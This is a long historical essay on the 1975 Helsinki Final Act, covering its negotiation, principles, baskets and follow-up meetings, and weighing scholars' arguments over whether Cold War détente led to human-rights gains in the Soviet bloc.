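# The Helsinki Final Act and whether Cold War détente led to human-rights commitments

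## What the Helsinki Final Act was and what it said

The Helsinki Final Act is the closing document of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), an East–West negotiation that ran from 1972 to 1975. The leaders of thirty-five states signed it in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. They came from the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania, which refused to take part, and Andorra. The text contains rules on frontiers and the use of force, plans for trade and scientific exchange, and promises about human rights, travel and the flow of information. It is not a treaty, and no court can enforce it.

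Many people criticised President Gerald Ford for signing the Final Act because they thought he was accepting Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Dissidents in the communist states soon began to cite it against their own governments. Decades later, the Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2019), an official American overview, credited the negotiations that grew out of the Final Act with a pivotal role in ending the Cold War. The Commission is not a neutral source, because Congress created it in 1976 to support the people who were monitoring the Final Act.

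### Two blocs and the fear of war

The Cold War grew out of the Second World War, which ended in 1945 with Soviet troops holding the eastern half of Europe. Communist governments took power there. Most of the western half allied itself with the United States in NATO from 1949, and the Soviet Union formed the Warsaw Pact with its own allies in 1955. Germany was divided too. In 1949 the American, British and French occupation zones became the Federal Republic of Germany (West Germany), and the Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic (East Germany). Berlin lay well inside the Soviet zone, but American, British and French troops stayed in its western sectors. No peace treaty had settled Germany's borders. Poland had taken over German land up to the Oder and Neisse rivers, and West Germany did not accept the loss until 1970. A quarrel over Berlin or a frontier could therefore have drawn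 in both alliances.

By the 1960s, a war between the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed both. They came close to one during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. TheCollector's *5 Events That Characterized Cold War Détente* traces the first nuclear arms-control pacts, beginning with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, to the fear caused by that crisis. The expense of the arms race was another reason to ease tensions. Each superpower was spending heavily to match the other's missiles, and neither could gain a lead it dared to use. The easing of tension that followed, from the late 1960s to the late 1970s, is known by the French word détente.

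Détente's early products were mostly survival agreements, limited to what rivals need to avoid war or catastrophe, whatever else they disagree about. Four of them form the background to Helsinki. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of July 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and states with them agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. In the Berlin agreement of September 1971, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France settled how people and goods would move to and from the city's western sectors. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the other two in Moscow in May 1972. SALT I (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles, so that neither side could expect to strike first and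 then block the retaliation.

Three of these four agreements deal only with weapons. The Berlin agreement made ordinary people's lives easier, but it did not commit any government to a duty towards its own citizens. That suited Nixon, whom the U.S. State Department's *1969–1976*, a short history of the Nixon and Ford presidencies, portrays as a realist whose central concern was managing relations between the great powers.

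### Who wanted a European conference

Soviet leaders had wanted a European security conference since 1954. According to the Helsinki Commission, they hoped it would serve as a substitute peace treaty, confirming the post-war borders and the communist hold on East-Central Europe. They also hoped to separate the United States from its European allies and keep West Germany out of NATO. Their original proposal left out the United States and Canada, and Western governments refused it.

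The idea of a conference on security and co-operation came back on 17 March 1969, when the Warsaw Pact governments called for one in the Budapest Appeal. Seven months earlier, Warsaw Pact troops had invaded Czechoslovakia to crush its reform movement. *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* (Bürgisser and Zala, 2026) contains 104 diplomatic documents that make the motives on each side unusually easy to follow. French diplomats suspected that the Soviet leaders wanted the West to move on from the invasion. Polish officials specifically wanted recognition of the Oder–Neisse line and of East Germany. In October 1969 Poland's foreign minister worried that Moscow, in its hurry, would settle for a thin agenda that left out the borders. Romanian officials liked the language of sovereignty and non-intervention because it might protect them from the Soviet Union, though they could only hint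 at this reason.

In May 1969 Finland, a neutral state with a long Soviet border, made the proposal workable by offering Helsinki as the venue and making clear that taking part would not imply diplomatic recognition of any other participant. This mattered because most Western governments did not yet recognise East Germany. The first replies were friendly but cautious. Most Western and neutral governments made American participation a condition, and many thought the unsettled German question was an obstacle.

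West Germany's own government did much to clear that obstacle. Willy Brandt, who became chancellor in the autumn of 1969, pursued reconciliation with the East, a policy known as *Ostpolitik*. In 1970 he signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in which West Germany accepted the Oder–Neisse line. His government then insisted that preparatory talks for the conference wait until the Berlin agreement was safe. The four powers secured it by signing the final protocol on 3 June 1972. To that extent the conference did depend on a survival agreement, but that dependence does not settle what the conference would go on to discuss.

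Western governments set other conditions too. According to the Helsinki Commission, they wanted a hearing for humanitarian concerns, attention to their own security, and no formal recognition of the status quo. They also obtained parallel talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe, where the Soviets had superior numbers. Enthusiasm varied within the alliance. West German officials wrote in May 1972 that better contacts between people and a better exchange of information would be the most important visible test of détente. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy under Nixon and Ford, told Ford in August 1974 that the United States had never wanted the conference and that the document under negotiation was meaningless. The Japanese ambassador in London, an outside observer, predicted in 1972 that any conclusions would come from "parties sleeping in the same bed but dreaming different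 dreams".

### From Helsinki to Geneva and back

Ambassadors began preparatory talks on 22 November 1972 at Dipoli, a student union building outside Helsinki. They expected a technical preliminary, but the talks took 199 days. The CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), which diplomats nicknamed the Blue Book, set the agenda, the rules of procedure and the division of costs. The six largest participants paid 8.8 per cent each, and the Holy See paid 0.2. The Blue Book already listed all ten principles that appear in the Final Act, including respect for human rights. Soviet diplomats had therefore accepted that heading two years before the summit, though the text under it still had to be agreed.

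The conference then took place in three stages. Foreign ministers met in Helsinki from 3 to 7 July 1973 to adopt the Blue Book. Their diplomats drafted the text in Geneva from 18 September 1973 to 21 July 1975, far longer than the Soviet side had wished. The heads of state and government met in Helsinki for the closing summit from 30 July to 1 August 1975.

Throughout, the participants decided by consensus, without voting. The Blue Book defines consensus as the absence of any objection that a representative submits as an obstacle to the decision. States took part as equals and formally outside their military alliances, so Malta had the same power to block a decision as the Soviet Union. Malta used that power when the preparatory talks were almost finished, delaying them by demanding the inclusion of Arab states. The rule also gave small countries a voice they rarely had. Bürgisser and Zala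 quote the British ambassador, who was pleased to hear Soviet diplomats defend their domestic policies in detail, in front of their allies, because Liechtenstein had criticised those policies.

The Helsinki Commission notes that requiring consensus produced weaker commitments than a majority vote would have. It also notes that because of consensus, every government had freely accepted every line, and none could later complain of being outvoted.

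### The ten principles

The Final Act opens with a declaration of ten principles to guide relations between the signatories. The table below summarizes them from the official text, the CSCE's *The Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975).

| Principle | What the signatories undertook |
|---|---|
| I. Sovereign equality | To respect each state's right to choose its own political system, laws and alliances |
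| II. Refraining from the threat or use of force | To use neither force nor threats against another state's territory or independence |
| III. Inviolability of frontiers | To refrain from attacking any frontier in Europe and from seizing territory or demanding it |
| IV. Territorial integrity of states | To refrain from military occupation, and to treat none as legal |
| V. Peaceful settlement of disputes | To negotiate, mediate, arbitrate or go to court |
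| VI. Non-intervention in internal affairs | To stay out of matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction |
| VII. Respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms | To respect individual rights, including freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief |
| VIII. Equal rights and self-determination of peoples | To respect each people's right to determine its own political status |
| IX. Co-operation among states | To develop co-operation in all fields |
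| X. Fulfilment in good faith of obligations under international law | To keep legal obligations, and to implement the Final Act |

The Soviet leaders most wanted Principle III, in which the signatories "regard as inviolable all one another's frontiers". Inviolable means that nobody may change a border by force, but Principle I still allows frontiers to change "by peaceful means and by agreement". That clause mattered most to West Germany, which wanted to keep reunification possible. Italian diplomats also cared about it because they hoped Western Europe would one day unite politically. The Soviet Union therefore got less than the permanent settlement it had sought since 1954.

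Under Principle VI the signatories agreed to refrain from "any intervention, direct or indirect, individual or collective" in each other's domestic affairs. Communist governments could cite this against Western criticism. But the principle applied regardless of the signatories' mutual relations, so it covered allies as well as enemies, and it expressly ruled out armed intervention. Read literally, it forbids another invasion like that of Czechoslovakia, which Brezhnev had justified by claiming a right to protect socialism in allied countries. Canadian diplomats had noticed in 1973 that the draft principles would contradict that claim.

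In Principle VII, the signatories pledged to respect human rights for all, to act in conformity with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and to treat national minorities equally before the law. They also called respect for these rights an essential factor for peace. They confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights", a statement that would prove especially useful to dissidents.

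Principle VI, on non-intervention in internal affairs, and Principle VII, on respect for human rights, are in tension. If a Western minister protested about the trial of a Soviet writer, this could be seen as intervention or as one signatory asking another to keep its word. The Final Act does not rank the two principles. It states that all ten are of primary significance and that each must be interpreted in light of the others. A Soviet official could still cite Principle VI, but he could no longer claim that human rights had no place in relations between states, because his own government had listed them among the rules for those relations.

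### The baskets, and a common mistake

Diplomats called the main groups of subjects "baskets" because, according to the Helsinki Commission, delegates literally dropped their proposals into a separate basket for each field. Basket I covers security. It contains the ten principles and a set of confidence-building measures meant to lower the risk that one side would mistake a military exercise for an attack. States agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. For a country that extends beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, the duty applied only within 250 kilometres of its frontier with other European participants. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary.

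Basket II covers trade, industry, science, technology and the environment. Much of it is practical, including provisions on hotel rooms and offices for visiting business people and on publishing trade statistics that communist governments tended to withhold. The signatories also placed a short chapter on the Mediterranean between Baskets II and III, largely at Malta's insistence.

Basket III, titled "Co-operation in Humanitarian and Other Fields", covers reuniting families, marriage between citizens of different states, travel, the circulation of newspapers, working conditions for journalists, and exchanges in culture and education. Some of the firmest wording concerns journalists, including an assurance that states would not expel them for legitimately pursuing their work.

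The Helsinki Final Act's pledge to respect human rights is Principle VII in Basket I, alongside principles on frontiers and the use of force. People often place it in Basket III, which covers contacts, information and culture. The confusion is understandable because, as the Helsinki Commission notes, officials later moved human-rights questions out of the security heading and grouped them with humanitarian ones in what is now the "human dimension".

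The distinction matters in practice. Principle VII is a general and nearly unqualified promise that the signatories "will respect" human rights, with no procedure or examples. The promises in Basket III are detailed, but almost all are hedged. The signatories "intend to facilitate" wider travel, will "gradually" simplify exit procedures, and will lower visa fees "where necessary". Someone imprisoned for handing out leaflets would appeal to Principle VII. A woman refused permission to leave the country to marry a foreigner would appeal to Basket III, in which her government had agreed to examine her request favourably but had not given her a right to leave.

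Because the pledge was in the security basket, Western diplomats could also argue that if respect for human rights was a condition of peace in Europe, a government that jailed its critics was breaking a security rule, and its neighbours had a legitimate interest in the matter. They could not have drawn this argument from Basket III alone.

### A promise without legal force

The Final Act includes a request that the Finnish government send the text to the United Nations, and states that it is "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter. That article requires member states to register their treaties, so the clause indicates that the document is not a treaty. Parliaments did not ratify it. Irish officials, who had to consider their own constitution, recommended signing partly because the principles were a statement of political intent without legal force.

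The Act was not legally binding, in good part because Western governments did not want it to be. A binding treaty would have looked like the peace settlement that the Soviet leaders wanted, with the borders and regimes of 1945 written into law. As a result, neither the human-rights pledge nor the frontier clause had legal force. The Act is usually described as "politically binding", the phrase in the OSCE's *Helsinki Summit 1975*. The other signatories can reproach a government that breaks such a commitment, but they cannot sue it. Many of the negotiators themselves doubted that reproach would achieve much. In July 1975 Roy Reeve, a young British diplomat in Geneva, circulated a parody called the "Ultimate Act", in which the participating states wished it to be understood that they were not committed to anything.

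Two provisions near the end of the document turned out to be important. The signatories agreed that each state would publish the text and publicize it as widely as possible, so a citizen of Moscow or Prague could learn what the government had promised without relying on a foreign broadcast. They also agreed to meet again in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss thoroughly how each state was carrying out the Final Act.

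This second provision was thin. It set up no permanent organisation and guaranteed only the one meeting, which was to decide on any others. For the next fifteen years the process survived because each follow-up meeting agreed to hold another. The Helsinki Commission gives the sequence:

| Follow-up meeting | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 1977–1978 | Open argument about broken promises, and no new commitments |
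| Madrid | 1980–1983 | Small additions to the text of 1975 |
| Vienna | 1986–1989 | Ambitious new commitments on security and human rights |
| Helsinki | 1992 | The first follow-up meeting after the Soviet Union broke up |

Negotiators in Stockholm reached a new security agreement just before the Vienna meeting opened. Experts who met on human rights and humanitarian questions in Ottawa, Budapest and Bern reached no agreement. The Vienna meeting launched a separate Conference on the Human Dimension, which met in Paris in 1989, Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991. In 1995 the CSCE became a standing body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

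### A floor or a ceiling

In July 1973, at the opening stage of the conference, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained to his Canadian counterpart, Mitchell Sharp, that "wars were not caused by problems of marriages, visas, travel or tourism". He said that Europe was living on a powder keg, yet people wanted to talk about visits to grandparents. According to Bürgisser and Zala, Sharp replied that a durable peace required breaking down mistrust through human contact.

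Gromyko was asking only for a survival agreement. Such an agreement may help enemies reach further agreements, because once the fear of war recedes, governments can raise harder subjects, and each has something to lose if the talks collapse. It may also limit further progress. Once the parties have what they most wanted, they have little reason to go further, and anyone who mentions prisoners or censorship looks like a threat to the peace. American critics of détente, led by Senator Henry Jackson, leaned towards this second view when they attacked the policy as amoral.

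The arms treaties and the Berlin agreement came before the human-rights pledge, which gives some initial support to the view that détente led to it, but the order of events proves little by itself. Western governments might have won the same promises, or firmer ones, by conceding less. The improvements that people in the communist states eventually saw might owe more to economic failure at home and pressure from abroad than to a document with no legal force. The question is whether détente, which both sides pursued to avoid war, made the later gains in human rights possible, or whether other pressures would have produced them without it.

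## The case that détente widened into human-rights commitments

In 1975 most observers expected the Final Act's human-rights pledge to change nothing, with good reason. Governments had been adopting human-rights declarations since 1948, as LeBlanc (2002) notes in a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, and authoritarian ones had usually fended off criticism by citing the rule against intervention. The Final Act also contained that rule, and few people expected the pledge to override it. Pap (2025), in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, recalls Kissinger's remark that the Soviets could write Basket III "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make.

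Fifteen years later communist rule in Eastern Europe was gone, and several scholars trace part of its fall to the promises of 1975. Daniel Thomas, a political scientist, gives much of the credit to the human-rights norms in the text. Sarah Snyder, a historian, stresses the people who campaigned on them. Michael Cotey Morgan, also a historian, thinks the Final Act mattered for a broader reason and denies that it ended the Cold War. The view has a popular following too. Peter Osnos, a former *Washington Post* correspondent and a guest of the Carnegie Council (2024), titled his book on the subject *Would You Believe . . . The Helsinki Accords Changed the World?*

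### Thomas's chain of causes

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the norms, or shared standards of proper conduct, agreed at Helsinki contributed directly to the end of communist rule. He disagrees with realists, who hold that states act on power and interest and that a document with no force behind it changes little. As a constructivist, Thomas thinks a state's interests depend partly on how its leaders want others to see it. He interviewed dozens of officials and activists from both sides, and he does not claim that norms alone ended communist rule.

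Morgan's argument has five steps, starting with the Soviet government's desire for recognition. Brezhnev wanted other governments to accept the Soviet position in Europe as rightful, which the Red Army could not make them do. He had staked his reputation on the European conference and said, "If Helsinki is held, then I can die." Morgan quotes this remark in a debate about his book that H-Diplo, an online network of diplomatic historians, published in January 2020 and the blog Diplomatizzando reposted as *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020). The Soviet Union sent by far the largest delegation to Geneva, while several Western governments sent junior diplomats to signal that they could walk away.

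To win this acceptance, the government signs norms it means to ignore. Brezhnev and his supporters expected the principle of sovereignty to protect them, and thought they would have to carry out only the parts of the agreement that suited them. They had a precedent. Stalin had signed a declaration at Yalta in 1945 promising free elections in liberated Europe, and he broke that promise without losing control of Eastern Europe.

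Before 1975, a Soviet citizen who demanded free speech could be dismissed as a mouthpiece for the West, but after Brezhnev signed the Final Act, the same citizen could ask why he was not keeping his promise. Thomas also describes the Final Act as a common platform around which opposition forces could mobilise. Baptists, would-be emigrants, national minorities and striking workers had little in common, and some distrusted each other, but all could cite the same document. Some formed Helsinki groups, which monitored whether their governments were keeping the promises.

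In the fourth step, foreign governments take up the complaints and raise them at the follow-up meetings. Finally, denial begins to hurt the communist governments. Most cracked down on their critics, but they still wanted Western loans, technology and arms agreements, which Western politicians found harder to justify to voters while the trials were in the news. Nor could the Soviet leaders easily disown the Final Act, because it also contained the frontier clause they had pursued for two decades. According to Thomas, the accumulated pressure weakened the viability of one-party rule and helped make the changes of 1989 largely peaceful.

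Thomas's causal chain depends on Helsinki having added something that earlier human-rights commitments lacked. The Soviet Union had already ratified the two United Nations human-rights covenants in 1973. These are binding treaties, and one of them covers most of the same freedoms. If citing a signature were enough, the covenants should have had the same effect, but historians do not credit them with one. Helsinki plausibly did add something, because Brezhnev had made the Final Act a matter of personal prestige, newspapers across the bloc had printed it, and the signatories had fixed a date to review it together. If these features explain its effect, the pledge mattered because of the bargain around it, and a general statement of rights signed on its own would have achieved much less.

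The link between détente and human-rights commitments also depends on contact between Westerners and dissidents. In the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* (2023), Daniel Fried, a former American ambassador to Poland, describes how the Soviet authorities, feeling secure, cautiously let in more Western students, scholars and journalists during the early 1970s. Some of these visitors met dissidents, and American embassies in the region began to assign diplomats to keep in touch with independent thinkers. When the Helsinki groups appeared, people who could carry their reports abroad were already in place. Fried was one of the young Americans who travelled there, so he is partly describing his own generation's achievement, but his point about contact is hard to dispute.

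The other is the harm repression did to the governments that used it. Pap summarises the historian Douglas Selvage's research in the files of the Warsaw Pact's security services. By 1980–82 the services had crushed organised dissent in most of the bloc, but they could not break up the network of sympathisers abroad, who kept lobbying while communist governments still needed Western trade and arms control. Selvage calls this "transformation by linkage", where linkage means making progress on one subject depend on concessions on another. His finding supports Thomas's last step, though it also suggests that economic need gave the norms much of their force.

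### The boomerang and the spiral

Two general theories describe how weak activists can move a strong state. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, both political scientists, set out the "boomerang" in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, influence flows in a local–international–local pattern:

1. Citizens ask their own government for a change, and it blocks them.
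2. They send information to sympathetic organisations abroad.
3. Those organisations persuade their own governments, or an international body, to act.
4. The foreign government or international body puts pressure on the government that blocked the citizens.

Keck and Sikkink name four tactics that activists use. "Information politics" means getting credible facts quickly to people who can use them. "Symbolic politics" means finding a person or event that distant audiences can understand, such as a famous physicist in internal exile. "Leverage politics" means recruiting someone with power over the target, such as a lender. "Accountability politics" means holding a government to its own declared principles, and Keck and Sikkink use the Helsinki accords as an example.

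Keck and Sikkink's boomerang works only if the foreign government has something the target government wants and is willing to use it as leverage. Western governments were often willing in the 1970s because the target was their rival, so historians should be careful in judging their motives. An American diplomat who read out the names of Soviet prisoners was both helping the prisoners and scoring a point in the Cold War, and the record of the speech will not show which mattered more. *Beyond the Boomerang* (Pallas and Bloodgood 2022) argues that conditions have changed since Keck and Sikkink wrote. The original theory still fits the Soviet bloc well, since citizens there had almost no way to lobby their own rulers.

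In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink describe a "spiral", a series of boomerang throws that move a government through five phases. Daniel Thomas wrote the book's chapter on Eastern Europe.

In the first phase, repression, the government silences its critics so thoroughly that little news gets out. This phase ends only when activists gather enough information to put the country on the international agenda. In the second phase, denial, the government rejects both the charges and anyone's right to make them, usually by invoking non-intervention. Risse and his colleagues count denial as a kind of progress, because a government that answers the charges has begun to care what outsiders think.

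In the third phase, the government makes tactical concessions. It frees a few prisoners or lets some families leave to win back aid or end its isolation, without changing its views. These concessions give people at home more room to organise, and rulers may find it hard to back away from their public statements. This is the most precarious phase, because a frightened government may return to full repression. In the fourth phase, human rights gain "prescriptive status": the government ratifies treaties, changes its laws and stops disputing that the rules apply to it. The fifth phase is rule-consistent behaviour, in which officials routinely respect rights.

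In this account, governments' reasons for obeying human-rights rules change over time. Governments first adapt out of self-interest, then get drawn into argument about whether the rules are right, and finally obey out of habit and because institutions require it. A government can also get stuck or go backwards.

The Soviet case fits this order badly. The Soviet government ratified the covenants in 1973 and copied the ten Helsinki principles into its 1977 constitution, which looks like the fourth phase. In the same years it jailed people who quoted those principles, as in the first phase, and cited Principle VI against its foreign critics, as in the second. A defender of the spiral can reply that a government reaches the fourth phase only when its officials argue consistently as though the rules bind them. That is a fair reply, but it makes signing a text weak evidence of movement along the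 spiral.

### Snyder's network, and how a complaint reached the conference

Snyder (2011) argues in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* that, after 1975, a transnational network of activists made human rights in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe central to East–West diplomacy, and eventually to détente. The network included dissidents, members of Congress, lawyers, journalists, exiles and sympathetic diplomats. In her account, Western governments needed persuading as well as Eastern ones. Bloed's (2023) review of the book highlights her point that activism became more effective as the movement won supporters who raised compliance with the Final Act in high-level diplomacy.

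Congress supplied the first such supporters. In August 1975 Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman from New Jersey, visited the Soviet Union and met dissidents and people refused permission to emigrate. She then proposed a body to monitor whether the promises were kept. Kissinger opposed the idea because it involved members of Congress in his diplomacy, but Ford signed the bill in June 1976. The resulting Helsinki Commission, which Snyder covers in a chapter titled "A sort of lifeline", combined senators and representatives with a few executive-branch officials.

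Suppose a Soviet engineer wanted to join his wife in the West, and the visa office had repeatedly refused him without explanation. In 1974 he could write to the authorities and wait. After May 1976 he could also take his papers to the Moscow Helsinki Group, which compared cases like his with the relevant provisions of Basket III, wrote them up as breaches and passed the reports to Western embassies and journalists. Foreign radio stations might then broadcast his story to Soviet listeners. In Washington, the Commission's staff translated and published the group's documents and held hearings on them.

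The reports then went to Belgrade, where the first follow-up meeting opened in October 1977. President Jimmy Carter had made human rights a theme of his foreign policy, and he chose Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, to lead the American delegation. Members and staff of the Commission joined it. Before Belgrade, diplomats had raised individual cases mostly in private between governments. Pap, citing Andrei Zagorski, writes that the Americans now moved to public "naming and shaming". The people they named included imprisoned members of the Moscow group. Several allies disliked this and feared for détente, but Snyder treats the meeting as a turning point, with a chapter subtitled "the United States transforms the Helsinki process".

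Robert Bernstein, the head of the publisher Random House, then founded a private organisation, Helsinki Watch, in New York in 1978. He had money from the Ford Foundation and encouragement from Goldberg, who had felt the lack of public support at Belgrade. Its staff collected reports from the communist countries and lobbied governments before the Madrid meeting. In 1982 it joined similar committees in Western Europe to form the International Helsinki Federation. European diplomats found it harder to dismiss their own citizens than an American commission, which they could treat as an arm of American policy. Helsinki Watch later grew into Human Rights Watch.

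Zagorski found that non-governmental groups never gained direct access to the CSCE and had to work through Western governments. Even the Human Dimension Mechanism, a procedure agreed at Vienna in 1989 that lets one state demand answers from another about a particular case, gave individuals no right to submit a complaint. An individual's case therefore reached the conference only if a Western delegation chose to raise it. This was more likely for people with organised supporters, which a provincial factory worker was unlikely to have. American academics, for instance, built the 4,000-member Committee of Concerned Scientists to defend Soviet colleagues, many of them Jews whom the authorities would not let emigrate.

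This dependence on governments is the main difficulty for Snyder's argument. If Western officials decided which complaints counted, the network might only have supplied material for a policy that Carter and then Reagan would have pursued anyway. Snyder answers that Congress created the Commission before Carter took office and against the wishes of the Secretary of State, and that the Belgrade meeting came later. Activists and legislators therefore acted before the executive did, at least in the United States.

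Some Americans also turned the Final Act on their own government. In the volume that contains Zagorski's chapter, Carl Bon Tempo shows that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People used American promises abroad to demand action on racial discrimination at home. Immigration reformers cited the provisions on family reunification. People in a democracy could evidently also use the tactic of citing their government's signature, which gives Thomas's third step some support from outside the communist world.

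### Morgan's standard of legitimate government

Morgan (2018) thinks that accounts centred on human rights miss most of what was at stake. In the familiar story, the West accepted Europe's borders in exchange for the East's promise to respect human rights, and that promise eventually destroyed communism in the late 1980s. In *The Final Act*, Morgan rejects the idea of such a trade because the document laid down rules for changing the status quo rather than freezing it.

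Morgan, who worked in the archives of eight countries, starts from a crisis of legitimacy, meaning that governments in both blocs were losing their claim to be obeyed. By the late 1960s the United States was mired in Vietnam, growth was slowing on both sides, France had defied American leadership and Czechoslovakia had tried to reform communism. Four leaders responded with détente, but with different aims. Brezhnev and Nixon wanted to stabilise the Cold War, while Brandt and Georges Pompidou, the French president, wanted to overcome it by reducing the barriers between the two halves of Europe. Morgan argues in the H-Diplo roundtable that support for détente made the conference possible and that the difference in aims made it contentious.

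Nixon and Brezhnev were content with survival agreements, and if they had been the only people negotiating, there might have been no Basket III. The human-rights commitments came from other governments, which used the relaxation of tension for their own purposes. On Morgan's evidence, avoiding war opened the way to the commitments but did not by itself produce them.

Morgan sees the Final Act as a new standard of legitimacy for European governments. It covered human rights, openness about military and economic affairs, freedom to choose alliances, and peaceful change of frontiers. He also notes that Western diplomats ignored the economic and social rights that the Soviet Union traditionally stressed, and Soviet diplomats did not press for them, so the signatories endorsed a truncated version of human rights.

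In this account, Brezhnev took a calculated risk rather than falling into a trap, and he gradually lost. Soviet leaders celebrated the Final Act as proof that their system had brought peace, and by the time dissidents and Western delegations began quoting its human-rights provisions, it had become part of the regime's own claim to rule. Soviet leaders could jail people who cited the Act, but they could not easily repudiate it, and they stayed in the CSCE through years of criticism at the Belgrade and Madrid meetings. They or their allies sometimes made concessions. In 1984, East Germany approved tens of thousands of applications to emigrate, which Morgan attributes partly to its leaders' sense that they had to honour their signature.

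Morgan argues that the CSCE helped persuade some communist leaders to relax some controls and strengthened those who wanted bolder reforms. He also argues that the Final Act supplied the principles for the peace that followed, above all the Charter of Paris of November 1990, in which the signatories accepted the Western reading of the 1975 text. He thinks the agreement changed the speed and manner of the collapse, but he denies that it caused the end of the Cold War. He calls it "just a piece of paper" that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, could have ignored, and he concedes that Gorbachev might well have followed the same policies without any conference.

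Gottfried Niedhart, a German historian of détente, objected in the same roundtable that even this claim was too strong. Morgan had written that the Final Act profoundly shaped the imaginations of leaders in the Soviet bloc. Niedhart asked whether that was true of Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania or Erich Honecker in East Germany, neither of whom showed much sign of it. He regards the Final Act as a catalyst for an existing Western strategy. Morgan's claim is easier to defend than Thomas's but harder to test, because the Final Act might have affected the speed and manner of almost any sequence of events in 1989.

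### What each account predicts

The three accounts overlap, and a historian could accept parts of all of them. They nonetheless lead to different expectations about the evidence.

| | Thomas | Snyder | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | The human-rights wording matters most, because people can quote it | The follow-up meetings matter most, because they give activists a date and an audience | The whole document matters, including frontiers, alliances and openness |
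| The dissidents | New groups form after August 1975, cite the Final Act and unite people with different grievances | Groups gain influence as they gain allies in Western governments | Groups are small and easily repressed, but they quote a text that the regime also relies on |
| The governments | Repression becomes costlier, and concessions follow foreign complaints | Western governments change their diplomacy before Eastern governments change their conduct | Eastern governments break the promises, refuse to renounce them and make partial concessions |
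| 1989 | Movements that grew around the norms weaken one-party rule and help to keep the change peaceful | Activists and their foreign contacts help to bring about the change | Communism might have fallen anyway, but faster or slower and under different rules |

Thomas's argument is the most vulnerable to the dates. If the main dissident movements were already organised before 1975, or would have formed over some local grievance, then the Final Act helped them but did not cause them, which weakens his third step. *Charter 77 Transnational*, a study based on archives in several countries, raises a related doubt about Charter 77, the Czechoslovak movement founded in January 1977. The movement's foreign ties also ran through the International Labour Organization and Amnesty International, which were outside the CSCE.

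Snyder's account would be weaker if Western governments raised and dropped cases only to suit their wider policy towards Moscow. Morgan's would be weaker if Soviet officials cared little about the Final Act after 1975, since his argument requires that they valued their signature too much to withdraw it. All three accounts would be in doubt if prisoner releases and border openings tracked loans and trade deals and had no relation to what was said at Belgrade or Madrid.

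## The case that the gains came from other pressures

People who doubt that the Helsinki bargain produced the later gains in human rights disagree about what did. The American conservatives who attacked Ford in 1975 thought détente strengthened the Soviet government's hold on its people, and their successors credit the military and economic pressure of the 1980s. Gottfried Niedhart, who disputed Morgan's conclusions in the H-Diplo roundtable, accepts that détente mattered but gives more weight to older Western policy and Soviet economic weakness than to the conference. Samuel Moyn, a historian of human rights, points to a change in political ideals that reached far beyond Europe. Some historians of Eastern Europe argue that the communist states had been talking about human rights for decades. Evidence for one of these explanations may count against another.

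### Détente as an obstacle

In the summer of 1975 most Americans who wrote to the White House about Helsinki opposed the agreement. Snyder, in *Jerry, Don't Go* (2010), reports 558 letters against it and 32 in favour in a sample of the correspondence. Her title comes from a *Wall Street Journal* editorial of 23 July that pleaded with Ford to stay at home. Two days earlier, Morgan recounts, the editors of the *New York Times* had written that the conference "should not have happened". The historian Floribert Baudet recalls that André Fontaine of *Le Monde* called the Final Act a "diplomatic gadget which no one will read".

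Fontaine thought the document useless. Most American critics thought it did harm because it made Soviet rule over Eastern Europe look legitimate. Ronald Reagan, the former governor of California who was about to challenge Ford for the Republican nomination, said the trip put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". George Ball, Under Secretary of State in two Democratic administrations, agreed that the West should not start a world war over Prague but saw no reason to toast the division of Europe. Leaders of Polish, Ukrainian, Hungarian and other émigré organisations compared the summit to Yalta. Reason's *Diplomatic Delusions* described it as a stunning Soviet victory that gave Moscow its substitute peace treaty.

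The Baltic states were the most sensitive issue. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and the United States had never recognised the annexation. On 25 July Ford assured a delegation of ethnic leaders that Helsinki would not change this. The next day he omitted a sentence repeating the assurance from his departure speech, although reporters already had it in their advance copies. Kissinger had insisted on the cut because he thought the sentence would insult the Soviets. The Ford Library's *Helsinki Trip* (1975) includes a congressman's request that Ford restate the policy at the close of the summit.

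The quarrel over Alexander Solzhenitsyn did Ford more damage. The Soviet Union had expelled the novelist in February 1974, and the AFL–CIO, the main American trade-union federation, gave a banquet for him on 30 June 1975. The State Department and the National Security Council staff advised Ford not to meet him because Soviet leaders might take offence. Ford's press secretary blamed a crowded schedule, but reporters pointed out that the president had found time for the footballer Pelé. The columnist George Will wrote that détente, as the United States practised it, "prevents even gestures of support for the cause of human rights". Ford's aides were reconsidering when Solzhenitsyn called the president's position on Helsinki a "betrayal of Eastern Europe", which ended any chance of a meeting.

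Will's complaint is a better argument than the one about legitimacy because it does not depend on how one interprets the Final Act. A government that wants its rival's goodwill has a reason to keep quiet about the rival's prisoners, and in this case officials put that reason in writing.

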